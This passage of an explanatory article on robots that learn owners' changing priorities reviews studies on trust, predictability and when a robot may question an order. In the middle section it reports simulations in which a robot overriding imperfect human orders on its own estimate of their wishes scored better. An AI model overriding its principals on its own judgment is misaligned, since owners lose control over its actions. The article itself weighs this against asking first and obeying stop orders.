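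A designer can make the robot discount old evidence, but it may then treat what its owner wants on one tired evening as a lasting change in preferences. Frequent adjustment could also make the robot harder to predict, which is how Bhat and Shi explain students' reluctance to rely on their adaptive adviser. But Bhat and colleagues cite a study by Natarajan and colleagues in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars kept adapting to their changing preferences. The robot could reduce both risks by telling its owner what change it has inferred and asking for confirmation before acting differently.

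### When to question an instruction

A robot that has learned someone's priorities will sometimes receive an order that conflicts with them. Bhat and Shi describe simulations by Milli and colleagues, who compared a robot that obeyed every order with one that acted on its estimate of what the person wanted. When people gave imperfect orders, the second robot could serve them better. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* cites a study with a similar result, in which a robot that could override people's preferences did better when it adapted to how cooperative they were than when it always obeyed.

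These results favour disobedience only if the robot's estimate is good. Suppose it is 90% sure that an order is a mistake. Ignoring the order gains 1 point if the robot is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, for an expected loss of 1.1 points. Asking "Do you want me to carry this over the laptop?" takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with the owner.

The robot should treat an order to stop differently. The owner may be giving it because the robot has misunderstood their priorities, so the robot shouldn't use its estimate of those priorities to decide whether to obey. It can stop first and ask afterwards, unless stopping is itself dangerous, as it could be for a car on a motorway.

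### From short games to long relationships

The experiments on trust and prediction were brief. Students in Bhat and colleagues' study had at most 25 minutes of game time per mission, and participants in Menkes and colleagues' study answered ten questions. Narayan's second test came no more than 36 hours after the first. Such studies can show whether a method works at the start, when people are attentive and the task is new. Failures are also informative, because people who can't predict a robot after careful teaching probably won't learn to predict it without that teaching.

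But the effects that Mitchell and colleagues fear develop over months, and priorities might change just as slowly. A short game can also exaggerate how closely people watch a robot. Bhat and colleagues paused the mission after every site to ask about trust and showed the outcome next to the question. Most owners would never review their robot's decisions so regularly. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* concludes that researchers don't yet understand how continuing interaction affects alignment.

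A longer study could follow people who use the same robot for several months. Researchers could plant occasional errors to see whether people still catch them, ask people to predict the robot's next action, and sometimes have them do the task alone to measure their skill. They could also change the task's requirements halfway through and record how long the robot takes to detect the change and whether its user still remembers how to correct it.
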